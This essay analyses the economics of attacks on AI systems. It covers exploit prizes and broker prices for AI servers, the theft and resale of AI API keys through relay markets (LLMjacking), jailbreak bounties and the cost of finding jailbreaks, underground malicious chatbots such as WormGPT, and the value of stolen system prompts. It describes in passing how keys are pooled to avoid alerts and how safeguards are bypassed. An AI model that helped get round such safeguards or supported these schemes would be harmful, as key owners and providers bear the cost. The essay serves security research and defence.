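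Contestants in Berlin received many small payments for exploiting AI software. The individual awards that Childs lists include 23 for AI targets, which averaged about $21,600 and totaled about $496,000 of the contest's $1.3 million. The award for the single Exchange exploit was more than nine times that average. In Ireland, the largest payments were for phone exploits. Contestants earned $300,000, $150,000 and $112,500 for three exploits against the Pixel 10, according to KultureGeek's *Pwn2Own*. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) reports a total of over $1.2 million for the whole event.

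The price gap between AI software and Exchange seems to depend more on what an attacker can do after a break-in than on how hard the break-in is. STARLabs needed five flaws to break LM Studio for $40,000, while the Exchange exploit used three, though the number of flaws is a crude measure of difficulty. A break-in at an Exchange server can expose a whole company's email.

Defenders of the comparison with ordinary software can reply that AI software is new and that exploit prices for it are still catching up. The top broker offer for an iPhone exploit rose from $500,000 to $2 million between 2015 and 2019. OpenAI has also increased its rewards, and the Container Toolkit prize rose from $40,000 in the March rules to $50,000 by May. But OpenAI may have raised its rewards more because of its own security worries than because of competition from other buyers.

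### What a broker might pay

Contest prizes are far below brokers' offers for exploits of the same phones and browsers. The Zero Day Initiative offered $300,000 for a remote attack on an iPhone 17 at a Pwn2Own contest in Ireland. The broker Crowdfense offered $5–7 million for an iPhone exploit in 2024, or 17 to 23 times as much. For a Chrome exploit, Pwn2Own offered $175,000 and Crowdfense up to $3 million, about 17 times as much. If the same multiples applied to AI servers, brokers would offer roughly $670,000 to $930,000 for an exploit that wins $40,000 in a contest.

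Web servers are a closer match than phones, and broker offers for web-server exploits are a much smaller multiple of contest prizes. Wiz offered $300,000 for an nginx exploit in 2025. Zerodium raised its offer for an Apache or IIS exploit from $250,000 to $500,000 in January 2019, about 1.7 times the Wiz prize. At that ratio, the $40,000 AI exploit would fetch about $67,000. The web-server ratio isn't reliable either, because the products and years differ, but the highest estimate is about 14 times the lowest, so contest prizes alone aren't enough to determine what a broker would pay.

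I expect exploits for most AI software to be priced closer to the web-server figure, because governments pay so much for phone exploits to read the messages of particular people, and an inference server at an ordinary company rarely offers anything comparable. A government might pay closer to a phone price for an exploit against a server that handles a target's private prompts.

Sponsors also set prizes for their own reasons. Amazon co-sponsored the Berlin contest, which let the organiser raise the prize for Firecracker, a tool Amazon developed (Childs, 2026, *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*). The prize was $100,000, compared with $60,000 for Docker, which does a related job. Winnings also depend on a random draw for who goes first, because later successes against the same target earn less. The second team to break LM Studio got $20,000, half of what STARLabs had received the day before.

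A contest prize may be higher or lower than the private market price. Winners also get publicity and a legal sale, so they might accept less than a broker would pay. But the contest attracted more sellers than it could easily handle. Childs (2026) says in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* that an "overwhelming" number of registrations in Berlin led the organiser to cap entries at 80 in Ireland. He doesn't break the registrations down by category, but he says the AI targets drew such enthusiasm that the organiser brought them straight back. That suggests $40,000 covers the cost of finding many of these flaws.

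Different people also keep finding the same flaws. Nine of the 23 paid AI entries in Berlin relied at least partly on a flaw that the vendor or an earlier contestant already knew, compared with one of the 13 other paid entries. The sample is small, and five of the nine were attacks on coding agents. Still, a broker would hesitate to pay much for exclusive rights to a flaw that somebody else is likely to find.

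All these prizes are for breaking software. The Zero Day Initiative excludes jailbreaks that don't cross a security boundary, and for the coding agents in Ireland it also excluded prompts that coerce a model into malicious actions. A contestant who hijacks an agent purely by persuading its model wins nothing, even if the same attack would work on a real victim. The contests therefore provide good evidence about flaws in AI servers but almost none about prompt injection.

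### Attacks on real servers

Attackers are interested in AI servers. On 21 April 2026 the code-sharing site GitHub published an advisory about a flaw in LMDeploy, an inference server from Shanghai AI Laboratory. The flaw let an outsider make the server fetch addresses inside its owner's network. Sysdig recorded the first attempt to exploit it 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared, on a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers. In eight minutes the attacker tried to get cloud credentials, looked for databases and tested a command that can disrupt a group of model servers.

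The 12-hour figure needs some caution because LMDeploy's project page had carried the advisory since 18 April, about three and a half days before the attack. Sysdig set up the decoy only after the main advisory appeared, so it couldn't have seen earlier attempts. The episode shows what an attacker wanted, but since the target was a decoy, it doesn't show that anyone made money.

Nobody had published exploit code for the flaw, but Sysdig thinks the advisory was detailed enough to write a working exploit from scratch. LMDeploy is also fairly obscure, with an order of magnitude fewer GitHub stars (a rough measure of popularity) than vLLM or Ollama. Both facts make a high price for a zero-day harder to justify. An attacker who can read an advisory and start attacking within hours has little reason to buy an exploit unless the target installs updates quickly.

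Sometimes attackers don't need an advisory. Ray is a program that spreads work across many machines, and AI companies use it to train and run models. By default, anyone who can reach a Ray cluster over the network can give it jobs to run. In March 2024 the security company Oligo disclosed that attackers had been using this for months to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials, in a campaign it named ShadowRay. Anyscale, which develops Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, because it had designed Ray for networks closed to outsiders. In November 2025 Oligo described a second campaign, in which attackers used exposed clusters to mine cryptocurrency and to find and infect other clusters.

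A software fix can't easily end this kind of attack, because the program is doing what its developers intended. The owner has to close off network access or add a password. Besides its official flaw, LMDeploy had a similar weakness. Some of its administrative commands required no password by default. An attacker who wants chip time from any available server can look for careless owners at almost no cost. Exploit prices matter mainly to an attacker who wants one particular, well-protected server.

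### When one company runs all the servers

The view is weakest for a large provider that hosts its own model. A phone exploit keeps working on every phone whose owner hasn't installed the fix, but a provider can fix its own servers without waiting for its customers. The exploit may be worthless within a day of the provider noticing the attack.

This may partly explain why OpenAI's highest reward is far below the $2 million that Apple offers for its most serious exploit chains. A flaw in an iPhone can threaten hundreds of millions of devices for as long as their owners put off updating, whereas OpenAI can fix a flaw in ChatGPT for everyone at once. The comparison isn't exact, since Apple's top bounty requires a complete chain and OpenAI's covers a wider range of flaws.

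Software that companies install themselves is more like a phone in this respect. Each company has to update its own copy of LMDeploy or LiteLLM, and some will take months. But once the vendor publishes a fix, the flaw is available to everyone, so nobody will pay much for it even while it still works.

A fix also can't recover what an intruder has already copied. The provider can cut off the intruder's use of its chips and cancel stolen keys, but stolen prompts and model weights stay useful after the exploit stops working. A buyer who wanted the weights of a leading model might pay a great deal for an exploit that worked for one day, if that was long enough to copy the files.

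## The view that the money is in stolen access

Someone who only wants to use a leading model, or to sell access to it, needs just a copied API key, not the model's weights or an exploit against its servers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills of up to $1 million* (2026) describes an incident, investigated by Google, in which an attacker made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The attacker was supplying Jet Night, a reseller that charges about $60 a month for unlimited use. People who think the money is in stolen access point out that this business already has suppliers, prices and customers, and rarely needs a new exploit.

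### Where the access comes from

Many stolen logins come from infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, keys and login cookies from an infected computer. A login cookie keeps a browser signed in, so a thief who copies one can often skip the password and the code sent to the user's phone. Okta, which sells login software, studied a batch of this data from 5,871 infected machines that criminals released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta found 561 login cookies for Anthropic, of which 164 had not expired, but only 24 working API keys for AI services.

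That is one working key for every 245 machines. Okta also says most of the machines held AI-related logins, but the great majority of these were Google logins, which cover email and everything else a person does with a Google account. But the batch was a free sample meant to attract paying subscribers, so the sellers may have kept back the best keys.

Developers also leak keys by accident. One group collected API keys from public code on GitHub and tested them with requests too small to trigger the owners' alerts. Other attackers hide malicious code in packages, the ready-made software that developers download. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes packages that steal a developer's keys and then infect whatever the developer releases next. It thinks two such campaigns, Shai-Hulud and Miasma, stole enough credentials to supply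 resellers for years.

A login to a company's cloud account can be worth more than a single key, because the thief may be able to create new keys, remove spending limits and turn off alerts. In several incidents that Google's Mandiant team investigated, the attackers turned on the cloud provider's AI services, which had been off in the victim's account. Google's findings include one software flaw, in the LiteLLM gateway, but the attacker must already have had a key, because they used the flaw to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials.

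Resellers can also get cheap access without stealing from another customer. Okta's *Free tokens for sale* describes a reseller called Poison Claude that pools new accounts on Amazon's cloud service, each of which comes with $100 of free credit, and spends the credit on its own customers' requests. Another reseller, Ecomagent, claims to use credits meant for startups. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes a third method, in which fraudsters pay a small amount with a temporary card, use as much as they can and then reverse the payment. The provider bears the cost of these frauds, so no other customer receives a large bill.

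Identity checks have made new accounts harder to open, but paying people to open them is cheap. For *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed Indonesians whom brokers paid to open Claude accounts for other people. One woman earned about $1 for an account. A student described jobs that paid about $3 in total, which she split with the person she had recruited. Each account cost the brokers more than these fees, because they also supplied the payment cards and covered the subscriptions.

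Bots do much of the signing up where no face check is required. Okta counted more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for one AI video service, from only 251 internet addresses. It's unclear how fast they came, since Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, puts them within one month (about 3,500 a day), while Okta's technical post gives just over three years (fewer than 100 a day).

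### From a stolen key to a paying customer

Someone has to check that stolen access works before selling it. The best-documented example is Operation Bizarre Bazaar, which the company Pillar Security observed through honeypots that looked like carelessly configured AI servers. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* describes a three-part operation. One set of machines searched the internet for AI services that their owners had left open. A second tested what each service could do. A marketplace called silver.inc then sold access to more than 30 model providers at 40–60% below the official price and took payment by PayPal and cryptocurrency.

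Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, but this number is a poor measure of sales. By the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for ways into companies' internal systems. The evidence that anyone made money is the marketplace, not these sessions or the attack on Sysdig's decoy server.

A reseller also needs software that hides the stolen keys, spreads requests across them and bills each customer. The free programs OneAPI and NewAPI do this. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic study of unofficial resellers, identified 17 services and found that 11 ran on OneAPI or its derivatives. Setting up such a service is therefore not much harder than setting up an online shop, and the main constraint is getting a steady supply of working accounts.

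Pooling many keys helps maintain that supply. A relay that Sysdig examined in early 2025 held 55 keys for the Chinese company DeepSeek's models alone, according to Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys*. Its operators spread use across the keys so that no owner's bill would rise enough to attract attention. When a provider blocks an account, some sellers replace it for free, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), which summarizes a Financial Times article.

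Other resellers use a key as fast as they can before its owner notices. Unit 42 has seen attackers connect stolen credentials to a relay within minutes. In May 2026 an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests through one company's cloud account in two minutes, until the service began limiting the rate. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that the security company CrowdStrike thought many of these requests came from a reseller's customers, because they varied in length and went to several models in several regions.

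### How the trade grew

Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined the word LLMjacking in May 2024. On one day that July, it recorded more than 85,000 requests made through stolen Amazon accounts. Sysdig warned that an attack on the best models of the time could cost the victim over $100,000 a day, CyberInsider reported. By 2026, Mandiant was seeing fraudulent charges above that level in real incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*.

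Many of the early users were hobbyists. They shared relays on Discord and the message board 4chan, and used them for sexual images, school essays and scripts, some of them malicious. Microsoft sued one such group in December 2024. It alleged that the network, which it calls Storm-2139, had collected customers' exposed credentials, bypassed the safeguards on Microsoft's AI service and resold access to it. In February 2025 Microsoft named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said that customers had used the service to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. The official service would have refused to make those images, so a discount can't have been these customers' only reason for buying.

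By February 2026, *LLMjacking* (Morin, 2026) described an industrialised black market. Morin works for Sysdig, which coined the term "LLMjacking" and has an interest in its success, but Jamie Collier, a threat analyst at Google, gives a similar account. He said his team had seen only a few incidents at the start of 2026 but now saw a whole ecosystem, in which some criminals break into cloud accounts and others resell the access.

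Collier also said private AI accounts sell for little on criminal forums and company accounts sell for more. According to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem*, Google found that the average price of an AI account on these forums more than doubled in 2026. Demand has probably grown, but the average would also rise if sellers offered more company accounts or providers' checks made accounts scarcer.

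### From the victim's bill to the reseller's profit

Providers bill by the token, a small piece of text, and the victim's bill is the number of tokens used times the official price. The reseller's customers pay far less. The conversion is:

**reseller's revenue = victim's bill × share used by paying customers × price charged as a share of the official price**

In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a stolen key is used to run up a bill of $1 million, about the size of the one in the Jet Night case. The reseller buys the key for $5,000. Paying customers use 90% of the tokens, and tests and the thief's own requests use the rest. Payment fees, refunds, servers and support take 20% of the reseller's revenue.

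Poison Claude says it charges 5–15% of the official price. At 10%, the customers pay $90,000. Running costs take $18,000 and the key $5,000, which leaves a profit of $67,000, or 6.7% of the bill. The result depends mostly on the discount:

| How the reseller charges | Revenue | Profit | Profit as a share of the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the official price, as on silver.inc | $450,000 | $355,000 | 35.5% |
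| 10%, as at Poison Claude | $90,000 | $67,000 | 6.7% |
| 3%, the largest discount Google found | $27,000 | $16,600 | 1.7% |
| $60 a month for unlimited use, as at Jet Night | $6,700 | $300 | 0.03% |

The last row needs one more assumption, because a subscriber on an unlimited plan pays the same however many tokens they use. If each subscriber used $90 worth of tokens in the eight hours, it would take 10,000 subscribers to use $900,000 worth. Together they would pay $600,000 a month, or about $6,700 per eight hours. With fewer subscribers, each using more, the revenue would be lower. To match the per-token reseller's $90,000, Jet Night would need 135,000 subscribers. For comparison, a page that Poison Claude accidentally left open, found by Okta, showed a total of 881 users, 872 of them active.

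Jet Night's low price therefore makes sense only if its access costs almost nothing. Google concludes that the service can profit only with stolen keys, but that doesn't follow, since Poison Claude claims to offer larger discounts by using up free credit. Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, describes another method, in which resellers split a $200 monthly subscription among several users. The subscription allows much more use than $200 would buy at the per-token price. Qian says it is hard to verify how much of the supply comes from such methods and how much from stolen payment cards.

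Even so, the per-token calculation supports the view that a good key is worth stealing. The hijacked eight-chip server in the earlier example brought in $1,440 in a month from resold chip time, while the stolen key brings in $90,000 in eight hours because it draws on the provider's whole fleet of servers. The calculation also explains why company accounts cost more, since using $1 million worth of tokens on free credit would take 10,000 new Amazon accounts with $100 of credit each.

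Reselling access may not be the most profitable crime open to someone with a company's cloud login. The model of ransomware described earlier assumed a ransom of $165,000, nearly twice the reseller's revenue at a 90% discount. But a thief may not have to choose. In one of Google's cases, an attacker who broke in for AI access also searched the victim's databases for passwords and sensitive data.

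### Who buys

The largest known group of customers is in China, where Anthropic and some other American companies don't offer their models. Qian describes professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who use relay services openly and pay through ordinary Chinese payment apps. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* reports that, according to an occupant, six of the roughly 30 tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to Claude. The 17 services in *Real Money, Fake Models* appear in 187 research papers, mostly by authors at institutions in places such as China where access is restricted.

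These customers get around a ban and save money. Qian says a dollar's worth of tokens usually sells for one yuan, which is about 86% off at seven yuan to the dollar. Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, tracked 49 relay services and found median discounts of 94–98% at the ten cheapest. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or about two cents, per dollar of credit, not the 13 cents Lenhard reports.

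Some of the discount isn't real, because customers can't see which model answered and may be getting a cheaper one. The study of shadow services tested for this, and Qian reports that one supposed version of Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical benchmark, compared with almost 84% for the official service. If a reseller charges 5% of the official price for an expensive model but secretly uses one that costs a tenth as much, the customer is paying half the official price of the cheaper model, and the reseller may be able to profit without stealing anything.

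The reseller can also keep a copy of every prompt and answer and sell these records to people training other models. Some Chinese developers told Qian that the records bring in more profit than the access does. Qian couldn't confirm that resellers sell them systematically. If they do, estimating revenue from the bill understates what a relay service earns.

Criminals also buy stolen access because using someone else's account hides their identity. Investigators who trace an attack back to the model provider find the company whose key was stolen, or the relay service. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) describes a hacking tool called MONST3R-AI, whose buyers paste in stolen keys, set a budget and give it a list of targets. The seller claims 1,072 findings on 199 machines, which the security company Bitsight couldn't verify.

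Using a relay service exposes criminals to its operator, who can read everything they send and could sell it or use it for blackmail. Bitsight, which followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026, found that skilled users were increasingly interested in open-weight models. They can run these on rented servers where no provider checks requests, keeps logs or closes accounts. That may leave the relays with less skilled criminals and people who mainly want a discount.

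### Whether restricted models fetch more

AI companies now give only approved users access to some of the models that are best at hacking. OpenAI does this through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI told members to switch to physical security keys or to passkeys, which replace a password with a secret stored on a device. A criminal can't get such a model just by opening an account, so stolen access to one might sell for more than the official price instead of a tenth of it.

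The evidence so far doesn't include a sale of stolen access to a restricted model. Poison Claude and Ecomagent, whose lists Okta published, offered only ordinary commercial models. A ban alone doesn't create a premium, as the Chinese market shows. Claude is unavailable in China, but resellers still sell access there at a large discount because they can open accounts in Indonesia or any other country Anthropic serves. A premium requires a shortage of accounts, and a restricted model has few enough approved users to create that shortage.

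Such an account would be difficult to resell, however. A provider that has vetted a small number of customers is more likely to notice when one of them starts sending requests on behalf of hundreds of strangers. The seller would therefore be limited to one or two buyers, who would have trouble checking that they were getting the restricted model. A buyer should pay no more than the extra profit the restricted model would bring compared with the best model they can already get. For a criminal who wants to write scam emails, that is close to nothing. A group that needs new exploits might pay a lot, but it could use a stolen account itself instead of selling it.

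### What reduces the prize

Most of the figures on stolen access come from companies that sell protection against it. Unit 42 follows its account of the thefts with a list of Palo Alto Networks products, and Okta recommends its own login tools. The bills are probably real, but companies call in incident responders after large losses rather than small ones, so the published cases are unusually expensive. Some of them may also describe the same incident. Kirk mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud, which closely matches Unit 42's description of its own cases.

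Some attackers run up large bills without making any money. CrowdStrike distinguishes LLMjacking from "cost harvesting", in which an attacker deliberately runs up a victim's bill to do damage. Bills are also higher than the cost of the resources used, because the official price includes the provider's profit. Unit 42 says victims have very little chance of getting their money back.

A spending cap limits both the victim's loss and the thief's income. OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers let customers set one on each key. With a cap of $100, a reseller who charges 10% of the official price would earn only $10 from a stolen key. Selling tokens worth $1 million at official prices would take 10,000 such keys. Okta found 24 working keys in the free batch of stolen data it examined, so the reseller would need more than 400 such batches.

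A thief with a stolen login that controls a company's cloud account may be able to remove its usage caps, which is another reason for such a login to cost more than a single key. Caps also disrupt honest customers, because a busy product stops working when it reaches its limit. Unit 42 says many providers set no limit on usage for this reason. The keys most worth stealing are therefore likely to belong to companies that would rather risk a large bill than an interruption.

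## The view that jailbreaks and prompts are worth little to sell

A jailbreak only changes what a model will write for the person using it, so any profit has to come from what that person does with the answer. A stolen key, by contrast, lets an attacker spend another company's money, and a hijacked server gives them its chips and credentials. People who think jailbreaks are worth little also argue that hobbyists post them online for free, and that they are hard to keep secret because the provider can see every prompt that contains one.

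A buyer's alternatives limit the price of a jailbreak or prompt, as they do for stolen access to a restricted model. Suppose a scammer could make an extra $2,000 a month with a model's help, but could also find a working jailbreak online in an hour and values that hour at $30. The scammer would pay at most $30 for a jailbreak, no matter how much the scam earns.

### What vendors pay

OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, as Pringle (2023) reported in Fortune. Rewards ran from $200 to $20,000, but OpenAI refused to pay for jailbreaks because it thought they didn't fit a bounty programme, according to The Verge.

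Google also left jailbreaks out when it began paying for flaws in its AI products that year, and explained why in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes the harm hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks. If so, a vendor gains little by paying for one, because doing so barely reduces the supply available to attackers.

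The scope rules in Google (2023) did not allow a reward for getting a harmful answer that was already available online. Google's newer AI programme, from October 2025, still excludes jailbreaks. It offers up to $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*).

In March 2026 OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that aren't ordinary security flaws. It pays for prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent at least half the time, but not for jailbreaks. OpenAI said the aim was "to reward for bug fixes", according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*. Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* adds that OpenAI won't pay for problems that are easy to find or already widely known. Like other bounties, this one is based on what the vendor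 can repair, rather than what an attacker could earn.

Vendors do pay for some universal jailbreaks. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one in August 2024 and raised the maximum to $25,000 in May 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. That month, OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited experts to try the company's ChatGPT agent on ten biology and chemistry questions.

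| Buyer | What the finder has to supply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2023 | Any jailbreak | Nothing |
| Anthropic, August 2024 | A universal jailbreak | up to $15,000 |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | A universal jailbreak | up to $25,000 |
| Google, October 2025 | Any jailbreak | Nothing |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | A universal jailbreak for biology questions | up to $35,000 |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, March 2026 | Any jailbreak | Nothing |
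| OpenAI, April 2026 | The first universal jailbreak to pass five biology questions | $25,000 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | A universal jailbreak for biology questions | $50,000 |
| 0DIN, 2026 | An ordinary jailbreak | $500–1,000 |

Anthropic's current offer, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), pays on a sliding scale based on how detailed and accurate the company judges the forbidden answers to be. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised the full $25,000 only to the first person to succeed, with smaller awards for partial successes at OpenAI's discretion. If five equally good teams had entered and one was sure to win, each would have expected to win $5,000 of the full prize on average. In July 2026 OpenAI doubled the reward and made the contest a permanent private programme.

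0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme for AI models, is unusual because it buys flaws in other companies' models. 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists prices of $500 to $1,000 for an ordinary jailbreak, $2,500 for an escape from the closed environment in which a model runs code, and $15,000 for a way to extract a model's weights. It won't buy some jailbreaks at all, such as those that only get a Claude model to discuss illegal drugs.

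OpenAI's $50,000 is therefore 50 to 100 times 0DIN's price for an ordinary jailbreak. It is still far less than the offers for phone exploits, and none of the broker offers described earlier was for a jailbreak. A jailbreak makes a model more cooperative, but it doesn't give a spy someone's messages the way a phone exploit does.

### What a jailbreak costs to find

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. The older one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak because a publicly known method worked, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new method. Both figures are for jailbreaking safeguards against biological misuse, which companies make stronger than most of their other safeguards.

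The time needed to jailbreak a model depends as much on the kind of harm as on the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work, Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Recent models from different companies took between 30 minutes and five hours. He calls time a rough measure of difficulty, and AISI thinks a novice would need far longer than its experts.

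If an expert's time costs $100 to $250 an hour, 10 minutes costs $17 to $42 and seven hours cost $700 to $1,750. Someone with AISI's skills would profit from selling a universal jailbreak to OpenAI for $50,000, so they have little reason to look for criminal customers.

Anthropic's tests suggest a much higher cost. The company invited outsiders to get past a prototype of its classifiers, which are separate programs that check a conversation for forbidden content and block it. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and nobody succeeded. At the same hourly rates, their time was worth at least $300,000 to $750,000, for a reward of up to $15,000.

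These figures are compatible because they measure different things. AISI's hours count the time a successful attack took a team that had worked on jailbreaks for two years. Anthropic's total, which averages about 16 hours per person, includes time spent by people who may have had little chance of success. Davies says his team has also found attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and helped to fix them. Still, the claim that jailbreaks take little work is clearly true only for weakly defended subjects. A criminal may not need a jailbreak for those, since AISI found that models sometimes answered malicious requests without one.

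### What underground sellers charge

Some criminals have paid for help from language models. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searched nine underground markets and forums, covering November 2022 to October 2023. Among 13,353 listings, it found 14 services that sold a model's help with malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) or scam websites. Prices ranged from $5 to $199 a month. For comparison, one seller of ready-made malicious software charged $399.

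A subscription paid for a website and the running of the model, as well as any jailbreak the service used. Some services needed no jailbreak because their models had no safeguards. Lin and colleagues observe that services based on jailbreaks were often cheaper than those based on specially trained models, but their price list only weakly supports this. XXXGPT, which used a jailbreak, cost $90 a month, while Evil-GPT, which they class as running on an uncensored model, cost $10.

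Many people used malicious chatbots for free. Lin and colleagues also found 198 of them on two public hosting sites, Poe and FlowGPT. Of the 182 jailbreak prompts they collected in total, 127 were on the chatbots' own pages, where anyone could copy them. They recovered another 52 from 54 chatbots whose makers had tried to hide the prompts. Anyone selling access to a secret jailbreak runs the same risk, because a skilled customer may be able to extract the prompt and stop paying.

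The malicious chatbots on FlowGPT were free and heavily used, averaging about 10,600 uses each, compared with about 3,850 for a sample of 100 popular harmless ones. The figures don't show how many users were criminals, but a paid service had a lot of free competition.

The best-known service was WormGPT, which cost €109 a month. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments to it, worth $28,325, over less than two months in 2023. They call this revenue "staggering", but the reseller in the earlier hypothetical case took more than three times as much in eight hours from one stolen key. The revenue is also poor evidence of what a jailbreak is worth, because Lin and colleagues describe WormGPT as a specially trained model, not a jailbroken one. When they paid for access, they never received it, and other buyers made the same complaint. Some of the $28,325 may therefore have come from fraud, as in the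 markets for stolen passwords that Herley and Florêncio studied.

These prices are three years old. Of the nine services that Lin and colleagues had been able to try, only four still worked in March 2024. Three of the other five had stopped because OpenAI retired the models behind them.

A buyer today can compare a jailbreak service with stolen access, which the reseller Jet Night sells for about $60 a month. A service that charged $199 a month, the highest price in 2023, would have to offer a jailbreak worth the extra $139. A scammer would gain little from the jailbreak, but a hacker whose requests the best models keep refusing might pay the difference, especially if the seller replaced the jailbreak whenever it stopped working. The hacker would then be paying for maintenance, as a government does when it buys phone exploits, though at a tiny fraction of the price.

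### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may also give worse answers. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define the loss as:

**jailbreak tax = (accuracy without safeguards − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without safeguards**

Accuracy after the jailbreak includes only the questions the model answered, so the jailbreak tax measures the quality of the answers, not how often the jailbreak works. A tax of zero means the jailbroken model is as accurate as it would be with no safeguards.

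Instructions for a weapon are hard to grade, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary maths and biology questions, got past the refusals with eight jailbreak methods and marked the answers. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B normally got 93.9% of a set of school maths problems right. The worst method cut that accuracy by 91%, to about 8%, while the best methods had almost no effect on it.

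Meta's model refused maths only because the experimenters had made it do so. For a more realistic test, they reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drug trafficking, so that Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safeguards would refuse them. Two of the methods got answers more than 99% of the time. Accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about unicorns and magic potions.

Across the methods, there was no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced the model's accuracy. A seller can easily show that the model now answers forbidden questions, but that doesn't show whether the answers are right. A buyer who wants a program can run it and ask again if it fails, but one who wants a dangerous laboratory procedure may have no safe way to check it, and so should pay less for an unproven jailbreak.

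The jailbreak tax isn't a reliable defence, though. AISI says its universal jailbreaks produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Its testers keep working until they have a jailbreak that good, so the tax probably reduces the value of crude, free jailbreaks more than that of jailbreaks experts spend hours developing. That would leave some room for a market in good jailbreaks, even though many bad ones are free.

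### What a stolen system prompt is worth

System prompts are worth even less. 0DIN lists a reward of $100 for extracting one, but marks the category "N/A" for every model on its list, so it may not be buying any. The entry for one Cohere model links to the company's public documentation.

Developers can't easily keep a system prompt secret, because the model has to read the text to follow it. More importantly, a rival who copies the prompt of a successful product doesn't get the product's customers, data or connected software, and the next version may use a different prompt.

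A stolen prompt is worth no more to a rival than the work it saves. Suppose a developer spent 200 hours writing and testing a prompt, at $100 an hour, for a total of $20,000. Suppose also that a competitor could get equally good results in 50 hours, at the same rate, by studying how the product behaves. The stolen text saves the competitor $5,000, less the cost of adapting it to another model. Reselling it would bring in even less, because the second buyer could probably extract it from the product too.

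A prompt can be worth much more if a careless developer has put an API key or password in it, but then the value is in the key or password. A prompt may also show which tools an agent can use, which would help someone plan an attack on the agent. Other hidden text may be more valuable than instructions. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty accepts reports of models revealing proprietary information related to their reasoning, presumably because competitors could learn from it how to train their own models.

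### Low prices and large harms

One objection is that these bounties show only what vendors want to spend. Google's spending supports this. It paid $17 million in bounties in 2025, enough for 340 payments of $50,000, so it could easily afford to buy jailbreaks but has chosen not to.

Rewards for AI flaws also depend heavily on the events and programmes that vendors run. By October 2025, Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, according to SecurityWeek. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that over $400,000 of this came from one invitation-only event in Tokyo that April. OpenAI doubled its biology reward 11 weeks after opening the programme for GPT-5.5. Criminals' gains from jailbreaks can hardly have doubled in that time, so the increase must mostly reflect how much OpenAI wanted the reports.

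The objection is therefore right that a bounty doesn't measure an attacker's gain. It doesn't show that the gain is high, because underground prices were also low, and no vendor's budget limited those sellers. But those prices were for phishing and malicious code services. The only known buyers of a universal jailbreak for biological weapons questions are two vendors who want to fix the flaw, so their bounties are very weak evidence of what anyone else would pay.

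A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a common topic, criticises the programmes in more detail. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* reports that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty had rewarded only six findings, and that the recent average payment was $250, the minimum. That programme excludes jailbreaks, so the $250 can't be their price. The post also suggests that the low total is most likely because OpenAI's systems are already mostly robust. Its complaint about OpenAI's separate biology programme is already out of date, because OpenAI has since doubled the $25,000 reward and made the programme permanent.

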